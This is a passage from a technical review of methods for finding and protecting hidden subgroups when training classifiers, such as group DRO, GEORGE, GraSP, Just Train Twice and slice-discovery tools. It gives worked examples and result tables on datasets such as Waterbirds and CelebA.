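The paper writes this divergence with the two distributions in the opposite order, but its numbers match this formula. D is 0.527 for the original training data. Equalising the groups formed by A and Y raises the share of examples in which A points to the wrong label from 12.5% to 50%, and D falls to 0.113. D stays above zero because 80% of those examples have the same value of S. Equalising all eight combinations brings it to zero. Across the datasets, the absolute correlation between this distance and performance ranged from 0.73 to 0.97.

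With groups based on S, D stays at 0.527, because the researchers had built the training data with equally many examples of each value of S, leaving nothing to equalise. So for group DRO and resampling, there is stronger evidence that the wrong groups are useless than that they do harm. In the table, S groups did about as well as random ones, and they scored one point lower than ordinary training, which is within the variation between runs. S groups did clearer harm in the two methods that change the model itself, lowering the AUC by up to 0.14.

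Two further results matter when the groups have to be estimated. Splitting the right groups more finely made no significant difference. Group DRO and resampling helped less once more than 10% of examples had wrong group labels, but even with half the labels corrupted, the worse-off S group reached 74.1%, still higher than with ordinary training.

### Objections to the worst-group goal

When the groups are unknown, training can instead guard against every reweighting of the training examples, within some limit on how far the weights can move. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that for classification this largely reduces to ordinary training.

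Suppose a robust objective measures a classifier's error under the worst reweighting of the training examples, where no example's weight can more than double. The worst reweighting doubles the weight of the misclassified examples, so a classifier with 10% error has a worst-case error of 20%, and one with 12% has 24%. The worst-case error depends only on the ordinary error, and both rank classifiers in the same order until the worst-case error reaches 100%. In practice, developers train with smooth losses rather than error counts. For common losses, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the robust objective still leads to the best classifier for the training distribution. With limited data, a classifier that minimizes the robust objective also minimizes the ordinary average of a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers.

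The result changes if all examples in a group must share the same weight. Suppose the first classifier makes no errors in one half of the population and 20% in the other, while the second makes 12% in both. Doubling the weight of one half gives worst-case error rates of 20% and 12%, so the second classifier is now better. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend imposing groups, which they expect the user to supply from knowledge of the likely shift. Protection against hidden groups has to come from some assumption about structure, because reweighting examples freely does not provide it.

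This protection can be expensive. On one dataset, called Adult, where the groups were the classes, Hu and colleagues' method cut the worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1% and raised the ordinary error from 15.3% to 18.7%. In a letter-recognition task with finer groups, the worst case fell from 52.1% to 43.0% but the ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5% to 34.2%. A developer can limit this cost by guarding against smaller shifts. For small shifts and one common measure of distance, the quantity to minimise is

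average loss + √δ × (standard deviation of the loss across groups)

where δ is the size of the shift. At δ = 0 this is ordinary training.

Another objection is that a poor score for one group may not be a fault that training can fix. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally performs unequally across groups whose data differ. In the kidney clinic's salt version, both districts have the same risks (30% at high blood pressure and 5% at normal), but high pressure is more common in the south (60% against 20%). A model that gives exactly these risks has a squared error of 0.145 in the south and 0.080 in the north. No training method could lower either figure without new inputs.

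Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population so that its inputs match those of one group, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance in that group. In the example, weighting all patients so that 60% have high blood pressure gives an error of 0.145, the same as in the south, so the difference in blood pressure explains the gap. In US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predicting income than for predicting public health insurance. Passing this check does not show that a model is good, because a model that swapped the two risks, giving 5% to patients with high blood pressure and 30% to the rest, would also pass.

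Unequal difficulty can also cause group DRO to produce poor predictions for some groups when one predictor is used for groups with different risks. In the diabetes version, the risks at high and normal pressure are 40% and 20% in the south and 10% and 5% in the north. With blood pressure as the only input, the predictor with the lowest worst-group squared error assigns everyone the southern risks. The south's error is then 0.208, its minimum, and the north's is 0.092, so the north never becomes the worst group. A northerner with high blood pressure would receive a risk estimate of 40%, four times the true risk. Comparing each group's loss with the lowest that group could achieve would avoid this, but that minimum is usually unknown in real data.

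On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues cut the worst group's error from 25.1% to 7.1% without changing the features the network had learned, so most of the gap between groups was avoidable, at least on this dataset.

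## Can clustering stand in for missing group labels?

Group DRO requires a list of groups, and the wrong list helps about as little as a random one. A developer without group labels therefore has to estimate groups that resemble the relevant ones. Clustering is a natural candidate because it puts nearby examples together without using labels. Sohoni and colleagues turned this idea into a complete training method, GEORGE, first published in 2020.

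### How GEORGE works

GEORGE searches for hidden groups inside each labelled class:

1. Train a network on the class labels in the ordinary way.
2. Pass every training example through it and record its features, the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Reduce these features to one or two numbers per example.
4. Divide each class into clusters by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to these numbers. Try every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keep the one with the highest silhouette score.
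5. Split each cluster into five pieces. Turn a piece into a cluster of its own if that raises the silhouette score of its members and the piece is not too small.
6. Train a new network by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

The silhouette score measures how clearly clusters are separated. If an example's average distance is a to the rest of its own cluster and b to the nearest other cluster, its score is

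s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An example with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the example is closer to another cluster than to its own. Step 5 includes extra splitting because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare groups on which the network did badly.

GEORGE can reduce each example's features with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. It can also reduce them to a single number, the example's position relative to the boundary between the classes, which Sohoni and colleagues call the loss component. It chooses between the two methods using the silhouette score. GEORGE also assigns the validation examples to clusters and keeps the version of the final network with the best accuracy on its worst cluster, so it needs no group labels at any stage. The procedure takes two to three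 times as long as ordinary training.

### Why groups with different error rates are partly separable

The first network is not trained to separate the hidden groups. But if it is more accurate on one group than on another in the same class, the two groups must have different distributions of features. The prediction is a fixed function of the features, so if the distributions were the same, the accuracy would be too.

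Sohoni and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups in one class, where the network correctly classifies 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. Suppose a developer assigns every correctly classified example to the first group and every misclassified example to the second. The first group makes up 60% of the correctly classified examples, and the second makes up 80% of the misclassified ones, so this crude rule puts 65% of all examples in the right group, compared with 50% for guessing.

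The same rule works less well for rare groups. If the second group makes up 5% of the class, it makes up 17% of the incorrect set. That is more than three times its share of the class, but most of the set still comes from the other group.

The argument also requires an accuracy gap on the data being clustered. A large network that fits every training example has no such gap. For Waterbirds and CelebA, Sohoni and colleagues therefore clustered the features of a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, because the penalty pushed the groups further apart. Even then, the argument implies only that some rule can partly separate the groups, and a clustering algorithm may not find that rule.

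### The theorem and its Gaussian assumption

Sohoni and colleagues prove that, under strong conditions, estimated groups can be almost as useful as true ones. Suppose first that the developer knows the distribution of inputs in each group c and in the class y that contains it. Each example in the class can then count towards the group's loss with weight

w(x,c) = p(x|c) / p(x|y)

An input that is three times as common in the group as in the class gets a weight of three. The weighted average loss over the class then equals the group's true loss in expectation, even though nobody knows which examples belong to the group.

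The developer has to estimate these distributions. If no estimated probability is off by more than ε, the estimate of the group's loss is off by at most about 3Mε/π, plus ordinary sampling error, where M is the largest possible loss and π is the estimated share of the smallest group. If each group has its own distinct Gaussian distribution in feature space, a known algorithm makes ε shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The worst-group loss of the resulting predictor then approaches the lowest achievable value at that rate, which is also the rate with true group labels.

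The result assumes that the developer can observe the feature space in which the groups are Gaussian. The algorithm also requires the number of groups as input. The bound is loose for rare groups. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the data and M is 1, ε must be below about 0.0003 to keep the error under 0.1. GEORGE departs from the theorem by assigning each example to a single cluster, which worked better in early experiments than weighting by probabilities.

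### What GEORGE achieved

GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by less than two points on both. Group DRO with the true group labels reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on CelebA. In a third task, networks sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 after the researchers removed 95% of the eights from the training data. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 93.9% to 95.7%, compared with 96.8% with the true group labels.

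Sohoni and colleagues also checked how well the clusters matched the groups on which ordinary training performed poorly. Precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the group, and recall is the share of the group that falls in the cluster. The last column gives the share of runs in which some cluster exceeded both values.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
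| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 100% |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Blond men, pretrained features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 80% |
| Skin lesions without a patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 | 100% |
| Skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 | 70% |

The clusters contained most of each rare group but also many other examples. At the values in the table, the relevant Waterbirds cluster would hold about 270 waterbirds, only about 50 of them on land. Giving that cluster more weight still helps, because birds on land are nearly four times as common in it as among all waterbirds.

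On Waterbirds and CelebA, the silhouette score favoured the loss component over UMAP. The loss component is a single number per example, so GEORGE skipped the extra splitting. Its best-known results therefore come mostly from grouping examples by how wrong the first network was about them, rather than from clusters in a rich feature space. On CelebA, GEORGE did poorly even compared with two baselines that ran group DRO with the classes or with random groups, so the 13-point gain is weak evidence that the clusters themselves were useful.

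The researchers fixed the problem on CelebA by clustering the features of BiT, an image network that others had trained on a very large collection of pictures. Worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. On the other datasets, BiT features gave worse results than GEORGE's default. For example, clustering them never separated the eights from the other digits, so features learned on the task itself seem to matter there.

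The data used to choose the final network also made a large difference. Minority groups are more common in the Waterbirds validation set than in the training set, and Sohoni and colleagues had weighted the validation examples to undo this. When they dropped the weights, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 76.2% to 83.3%, close to the 83.8% they got by choosing the network with true validation groups.

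### Finding a problem without fixing it

GEORGE did not improve the results on skin lesions, but its clusters revealed that the ordinary model scored well partly because brightly coloured patches made many benign lesions easy to recognise. The task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and about half of the benign images, but apparently none of the malignant ones, showed a patch. The ordinary model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the benign images that had patches, and 0.875 when the only benign images included were of lesions that had needed a biopsy.

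The clusters separated images with patches from those without in over 99% of cases. In 70% of runs they also separated out the lesions that had needed a biopsy, which nobody had listed as a group beforehand. Group DRO with the true patch labels did not help either, and it barely lowered the training loss on images without patches. These lesions are probably harder to classify, which reweighting cannot change.

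A developer can also use accuracy on the worst cluster to check for hidden groups, but it may understate how badly the model does on them. For the ordinary model on Waterbirds, accuracy was 76.8% on the worst cluster, 63.3% on the worst true group and 97.3% on average. On the digits, accuracy was lower on the worst cluster than on the worst true group (92.3% against 93.9%), because some runs found a small cluster of sevens with a bar through the stem, which the model often got wrong.

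### Clustering gradients to resist outliers

A mislabelled image is hard to tell from a member of a rare group, because the model gets both wrong. Mislabelled images should be removed, but members of a rare group should get more weight. Sohoni and colleagues found that GEORGE worked despite wrong class labels only when there were fewer of them than members of the smallest group, which is about 1% of the data in Waterbirds.

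Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, proposed to cluster gradients instead of features. An example's gradient is the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to increase its loss fastest. For logistic regression with predicted probability p, it is

gradient = (p − y) · (x, 1)

In logistic regression, the gradient of the loss on an example is the input, with a 1 added for the intercept, multiplied by the prediction error. Suppose two examples of class 0 are at (4, 1) and (1, 5), which are 5 units apart. If the model gives each a probability of 0.02 of being in class 1, their gradients are only 0.1 apart. A class 0 example at (1, 1) that the model wrongly gives a probability of 0.9 has a gradient of (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Correctly classified examples therefore collapse into one cluster near zero, even if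 their inputs formed several separate clusters, while misclassified ones stay spread out according to their inputs.

The method, GraSP, then applies DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers, and does not need the number of clusters in advance. GraSP discards the outliers and runs group DRO on the clusters. The table compares GraSP with GEORGE. Recovery is the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if the estimated groups match the true ones exactly and about 0 if the estimated groups are random. COMPAS contains records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

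| Data | Recovery, GEORGE | Recovery, GraSP | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, GEORGE | Worst group, GraSP | Worst group, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points | 0.60 | 0.69 | 66.7% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 0.28 | 0.75 | 60.8% | 75.2% | 68.5% | 86.7% |
| COMPAS | 0.20 | 0.55 | 47.1% | 44.2% | 47.4% | 46.3% |

GraSP recovered the groups better than GEORGE on all three datasets, but its final predictor was worse on Waterbirds. The recovery index is an imperfect guide to how useful the groups are for training because it is computed over pairs of examples, so the 56 waterbirds on land hardly affect it. GraSP may also have discarded some of those 56 as outliers.

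Group recovery on Waterbirds stayed at 0.75 when Zeng and colleagues gave 2% of the images wrong labels and distorted another 3%. Whether this helps the final predictor is less clear. For both GraSP and GEORGE, their table lists the same worst-group and average accuracies, to four digits, for the corrupted Waterbirds images as for the online comments in CivilComments, so at least one of the two columns is probably a copying error. The remaining evidence comes from the artificial points. With 5% of their labels flipped, GraSP reached 80.0% worst-group accuracy and GEORGE reached 60.0%.

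### Neural classification trees

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, use a neural classification tree instead of clustering. The tree starts with a network trained for only one to three passes through the data. It then divides each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones, and trains a separate output for each branch. It can repeat this split once. For a new image, the branch with the highest score determines the predicted class and also indicates which kind of example the image resembles.

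The method assumes that a briefly trained network relies on the spurious feature. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which that feature points to the right label, and let ε be the share in which the network's prediction departs from the feature. In a two-class task, the minority's share of the errors is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95, minority examples make up 72% of the errors when ε = 0.02 and 32% when ε = 0.1.

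On Waterbirds, 82% of landbirds on water were in the hard landbird branch, and 92% of landbirds on land were in the easy one. At the training set's proportions, the hard branch would contain about 150 landbirds on water and up to 270 on land. Its precision for landbirds on water would be at least 0.36, close to the 0.33 of GEORGE's cluster for the same group.

The table gives worst-group accuracies from Garg and colleagues' comparison. It includes ExMap (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which clusters heatmaps of the image regions a prediction depends on, then retrains the last layer using the clusters as groups. In the coloured digits, colour matches the class in 99.5% of training images and is unrelated to it in the test images.

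| Data | Ordinary training | GEORGE | ExMap | Classification tree | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 84.4% | 86.1% | 89.3% |
| Digits with few eights | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 76.4% | – | 72.9% | 78.5% |

Both newer methods come close to group DRO with true group labels on the two photo datasets. Most of the other methods' figures come from earlier papers that did their own tuning, so small differences mean little. ExMap also uses the groups differently from GEORGE, so it is hard to say how much of its lead comes from better clusters. On the skin lesions, the tree has the highest AUC, but its lead (0.924 against 0.922 for ordinary training on images without patches) is no larger than the variation between runs.

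On the digits with few eights, the tree did no better than ordinary training. Garg and colleagues explain that a briefly trained network already recognises many eights, so routing examples by its mistakes doesn't isolate them. They say this limit applies whenever the minority's features are easy to learn.

### Tools that find failing subsets for people to inspect

Some developers want to know where a model fails before they decide whether to retrain it. They can search for error slices, which *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines as subsets whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and whose members are similar enough for a person to interpret. The search needs held-out data, because a deep network makes few errors on its training data.

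*Domino* (2022), one of the best-known tools, converts images to features with CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions. It then clusters the images into slices whose members look alike and lead the model under study to make the same kind of mistake. CLIP also supplies a short description of each slice, which may miss the real cause of the errors because it doesn't come from the model under study.

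*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by studying models that first predict concepts such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" and then compute the class from those concepts alone. It finds the concepts that most affect the wrong predictions, clusters the errors by the model's scores for these concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts that, if changed, would move examples out of it. This ties the explanation to the model's own calculation, but the method works only for models with such a concept layer.

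Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether such slices lead people to the right conclusions. They showed 40 slices from Domino and a similar tool, PlaneSpot, to 15 people, who described in words where they thought an object detector failed. The researchers collected other images that fitted each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. Participants were right more often with the tools than with a random sample of the detector's mistakes.

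However, a slice whose images clearly had something in common was no more likely to lead to a correct description, and people often described the same slice differently. A coherent slice can mislead because the tool selects for errors. Suppose a detector finds 90% of stop signs, in snow and elsewhere, and the data include 200 snowy photos, 20 of which it gets wrong. A slice made of 18 of those failures and 2 snowy successes would suggest that the detector fails in snow, although it does no worse there than elsewhere. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore recommends treating slices as a source of hypotheses and offers a separate tool for testing them, which gathers all the examples that match a description.

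Two other approaches bring in outside knowledge earlier. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses a language model to suggest possible causes of failure, then tests statistically whether errors are associated with them. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) has an annotator judge whether selected mistakes belong to the same slice. For several slices of toxic comments, labels for 2–10% of the examples were enough for competitive accuracy.

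### Monitoring medical models without known groups

Hospitals usually check a model's accuracy by recorded attributes such as age and sex, which may have little to do with why it fails. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, tested whether Domino could find more informative groups. They removed the true diagnoses from its calculation so that it could also sort new patients whose diagnoses are unknown. Each image i then contributes

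log Σ_j P(j) · P(zᵢ|j) · P(ŷᵢ|j)^γ

to the quantity that the best division into subgroups j maximises. Here zᵢ stands for the image's CLIP features and ŷᵢ for the medical model's prediction. A larger γ gives the prediction more influence. The researchers always used 15 subgroups.

The true hidden groups in real data are unknown, so Bissoto and colleagues first planted some. They added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, placing each mark more often on X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart. They treated the lines as a recorded attribute and the tag as hidden. Comparing accuracy between X-rays with and without lines missed most of the gap that the tag caused. The clustering method Domino had no information about either mark, but it found subgroups whose accuracies matched those of the planted groups.

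On unaltered images, they relied on two measures. The performance gap is the accuracy of the best subgroup minus that of the worst. Average purity checks whether subgroups line up with recorded attributes:

average purity = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_s n(s,a) / (n(s) + c)

A is the set of attributes, n(s) is the size of subgroup s, and n(s,a) is the number of its members with attribute a. The maximum covers only subgroups in which a is the most common attribute, and the constant c keeps tiny subgroups from scoring highly by chance.

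In the X-rays, Domino repeatedly found subgroups with under 60% accuracy, while most subgroups were near 90%. No group defined by recorded attributes had accuracy that low. Chance cannot explain the difference, since the accuracies of 15 random subgroups of equal size would typically span only about three percentage points. The subgroups did not match patients' sex, age or ethnicity. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that recorded attributes miss the main sources of variation, but low purity could also mean that some subgroups have no meaningful feature in common.

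For skin lesions, the subgroups did match colour and size. One subgroup had 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, and the model was only 5% accurate on it. The model must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant, so the subgroup is almost entirely false alarms. This is a serious weakness, but it may not reflect a hidden type of patient. Domino used the model's predictions to form the subgroups, with γ set to 50, and when cancer is rare, most of the lesions a model flags can be false alarms. The planted marks are therefore stronger evidence than the large gaps in real data. A hospital would still need diagnoses for some new patients to measure accuracy in each subgroup.

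### How clustering fails

Clustering can only recover groups that the features separate. In Sohoni and colleagues' digit task, a small convolutional network clearly separated the digits within a class, but a simple fully connected network did not. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) clustered raw pixels to fill in missing group labels and found the estimates less reliable on more complex images. The silhouette score is not a reliable way to choose features. On CelebA, BiT features raised worst-group accuracy to 87.3%, but their silhouette score was lower than that of the default features, so GEORGE's automatic selection would have rejected them.

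If the inputs contain too little information, no choice of features helps. In the diabetes version of the kidney clinic, blood pressure is the only input, so clustering within each class can produce only four clusters: ill or healthy patients with high or normal pressure. None of them corresponds to a district. Group DRO on these clusters would also ruin the risk estimates, because with squared error the worst cluster's loss is lowest when the model gives every patient a risk of 50%. GEORGE is better suited to tasks such as recognising birds, where the inputs nearly determine the label.

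Clusters can also reflect variation unrelated to errors. In the skin images, lesions with patches often split further by the colour of the patch. Such splits do little harm if the clusters still separate images with patches from those without. If the clusters mix the relevant groups, group DRO has nothing useful to balance. Clustering gradients reduces this risk by merging examples that the model already classifies well, but Zeng and colleagues point out that this also hides any groups among those examples.

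Clustering can easily miss small groups. The usual remedy is to use more clusters, but too many can lower worst-group accuracy. On the digits, GEORGE's worst-group accuracy rose from 95.0% with 2 clusters per class to 96.3% with 5, then fell to 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100, which is below the 93.9% of ordinary training. Very small clusters make the estimate of the worst loss noisy, so GEORGE sets a minimum cluster size, and Garg and colleagues merge any hard branch with fewer than 20 examples into its easy neighbour. A hidden group smaller than the minimum therefore can't have its own cluster.

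A developer has little way of knowing how many of the estimated labels are wrong. *Inference for Clustering* (2026) notes that no broadly applicable method gives valid measures of uncertainty for the labels a clustering algorithm produces. Repeating the procedure helps somewhat, since a cluster that appears in only 70% of runs is less trustworthy than one that always appears. However, a stable cluster can still be irrelevant. Sohoni and colleagues suggest using a small validation set with true group labels, if one is available, to choose the clustering that best matches those groups.

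## Can a model's own mistakes reveal the hidden groups?

GEORGE's best-known results came mostly from sorting examples by the size of a first network's error on each one. Other methods skip the clustering and use the mistakes directly. A model that has learned a spurious feature makes most of its mistakes where that feature predicts the wrong label, so the examples it gets wrong are roughly the examples in the minority groups.

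The list is useful only while the network relies on the spurious feature and has not yet memorised the exceptions, which usually means early in training. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a version of this for an idealised model of very wide networks. Let α be the majority's share of the data, and let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the spurious and the relevant feature. If

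β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

then for some time after training starts, the loss at the network's expected output is below log 2 for every majority example and above log 2 for every minority example. A model that gives both classes a probability of 50% has a loss of exactly log 2. With a majority of 95%, the spurious feature has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the relevant one. With a majority of 60%, it has to be five times as strong.

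### Just Train Twice

In 2021, Liu and colleagues built a simple training method, Just Train Twice (JTT), on this idea:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a second network on all the data, but count each example in the error set λ times.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples belong to the minority, and the error set contains 40 of these and 20 other examples. If each example in the error set has weight λ = 20 and the rest have weight 1, the minority's total weight is 40 × 20 + 10 = 810, and the total for the other examples is 20 × 20 + 930 = 1,330. The minority's share of the weight rises from 5% to 38%, even though a third of the error set is not from the minority.

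The table gives worst-group accuracies from the original experiments.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Average accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7.6 points.

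On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19% of the set. According to Liu and colleagues' figures, more than half of the images in the set were waterbirds on water, where the background matches the label. They suspect that the network misclassified these because waterbirds on either background make up only 23% of the training images. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so part of JTT's benefit seems to come from balancing the classes. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group hardly changed worst-group accuracy (86.0%), which suggests that the group proportions matter more than the particular images.

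Keeping the error set fixed also helped. When Liu and colleagues recomputed JTT's error set every 10 passes, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 77.1%. An older approach, which gives weight at each step to whichever examples currently have the highest loss, reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. This approach is close to the free reweighting that Hu and colleagues had shown to offer little protection.

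### Learning from Failure

A year earlier, *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) had trained two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and the other meant to avoid the bias. The biased network's loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Compared with the usual loss, this multiplies each example's influence on training by p^q. With q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its influence and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%, so training concentrates on the examples the network already predicts well.

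The second network weights each example by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + second network's loss)

Suppose the second network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. If the biased network gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.09. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.85.

On handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training images, the method raised accuracy on balanced test data from 35.3% to 63.4%, compared with 59.7% for Group DRO with true labels. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the method did worse than JTT, with worst-group accuracies of 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA.

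### Finding memorised examples after training

Both methods need a network that has not yet memorised the exceptions. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, from August 2026, instead uses a network that has finished training and fits nearly every example. Sagawa and colleagues had argued that such a network tends to classify the majority by a shared rule and memorise the minority. The shared rule works for thousands of images, so its predictions should survive small changes to any one of them. A memorised label depends on details peculiar to one image, so the prediction is more likely to flip when those details disappear.

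The test blurs every training image with the same filter, about a tenth of the image's width, and flags the image if the predicted class changes. Waterbirds has two classes, so splitting each into flagged and unflagged images gives four estimated groups. A new network then trains on samples in which the four groups are equally common. The last three columns show test accuracy.

| True group | Images | Flagged | Ordinary training | Balanced by blur test | Balanced by true groups |
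|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The test flagged 462 images, of which 169 (37%) belonged to a minority group. At these rates, balancing the estimated groups raises the minority's share of the training sample from 5% to about 22%, while balancing with true labels raises it to 50%.

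The evidence comes from one dataset, one training run and one amount of blur, with no comparison against other published methods. Balancing the four groups also gives the two classes equal weight. Some of the gain may come from this class balancing, which was not tested alone.

The flips may have a cause other than memorisation. Blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but keeps the broad colours of the background. A network that uses both would then rely on the background, which would change its predictions mainly for birds on the wrong background. In preliminary experiments, the test separated the groups less well earlier in training, which fits either explanation. If lost detail causes the flips, the test would work less well for small, sharp spurious features, such as the metal markers on chest X-rays.

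### Mislabelled and difficult examples

Mislabelled examples, which were also a problem for GEORGE, end up in the error set alongside the minority. Suppose 10% of the labels in the set of 1,000 are flipped at random, and the first network follows the spurious feature exactly. Its error set then contains 45 correctly labelled minority examples and 95 mislabelled majority examples. With 30% of labels flipped, the counts are 35 and 285. In both cases, upweighting the error set mostly teaches the second network wrong labels.

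Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels in Waterbirds to measure the harm from wrong labels. The test left out JTT but included AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first network found hard. AFR's worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 58.7% with 10% of labels flipped, and to 52.9% with 30%. Group DRO also gives more weight to high losses, and its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% even though it was given the true groups.

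One remedy is to correct the labels first. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) does this by comparing each example's label with those of similar examples. In Jo and colleagues' tests, a nearest-neighbour correction kept worst-group accuracy at 68.9% with 30% random noise. But accuracy fell to 7.5% when 60% of the labels in the minority groups were wrong and all the others were right, because a minority example's closest neighbours were likely to be mislabelled too.

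Jo and colleagues' own method weights training examples by their features, not their losses. An example gets more weight if its features resemble those of minority examples with the same label in a small reference set. The method still reached 85.3% with 30% random noise, but the reference set needs correct class and group labels.

Difficult examples cause a related problem, because a high loss can mean either that the background is misleading or that the bird itself is unusual. Fazla and Hashemi point out that a single score cannot separate the two, so they train one network to capture the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first does not explain. They then score each example's difficulty separately for both.

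Garg and colleagues found that JTT did worse than ordinary training on two tasks where ordinary training already did fairly well. On the digits with few eights, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. On skin lesions without coloured patches, its AUC was 0.862, compared with 0.922. This may be because the error sets consisted largely of untidy digits and difficult lesions. Poor tuning may also have contributed, since JTT with λ = 1 is the same as ordinary training and a thorough search should do at least as well.

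### Features that the network does not learn first

Nothing in pooled data marks a feature as spurious (the next section covers the proof), so these methods assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. Nam and colleagues compared a case where this holds with one where it does not. When the network had to recognise digits and colour was the spurious feature, its accuracy on balanced data was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on balanced data. When it had to recognise colour and the digit was the spurious feature, accuracy was 99.97%. In that second case, examples whose digit did not match the usual colour had no higher loss than the rest, so the model's mistakes could not be used to find the hidden groups, but the model also had no bias to correct.

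The assumption causes more trouble when the two features are about equally hard to learn. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial tasks in which they could set the complexity of each feature. The network learned the spurious feature well before the relevant one in some tasks, and learned both gradually and at the same time in others. They tested JTT and SPARE, a method from *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) that clusters a network's outputs after one or two passes through the data. Both methods found the minority in the first kind of task, but not in the second or in a set of composite images with more difficult features.

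Qiu and colleagues measured success by the overlap between the estimated and the true minority, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. In the example with 1,000 cases, the overlap is 40/70, or 0.57. In the difficult tasks it never reached 0.5. A low overlap does not rule out a useful result, since JTT's error set on Waterbirds has an overlap of only about 0.3 by Liu and colleagues' figures. Stronger evidence that the method failed in the difficult tasks is that upweighting the estimated minority did not improve worst-group accuracy. The spurious feature was still harmful in these tasks, because it slowed the learning of the relevant feature even when the two were almost equally complex.

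### Group labels in the validation data

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used a validation set with group labels to choose its settings. JTT's performance depends heavily on these settings. On Waterbirds, it worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes, and worse with fewer or more. The table shows worst-group accuracy when they chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and by average accuracy, which does not.

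| Method | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
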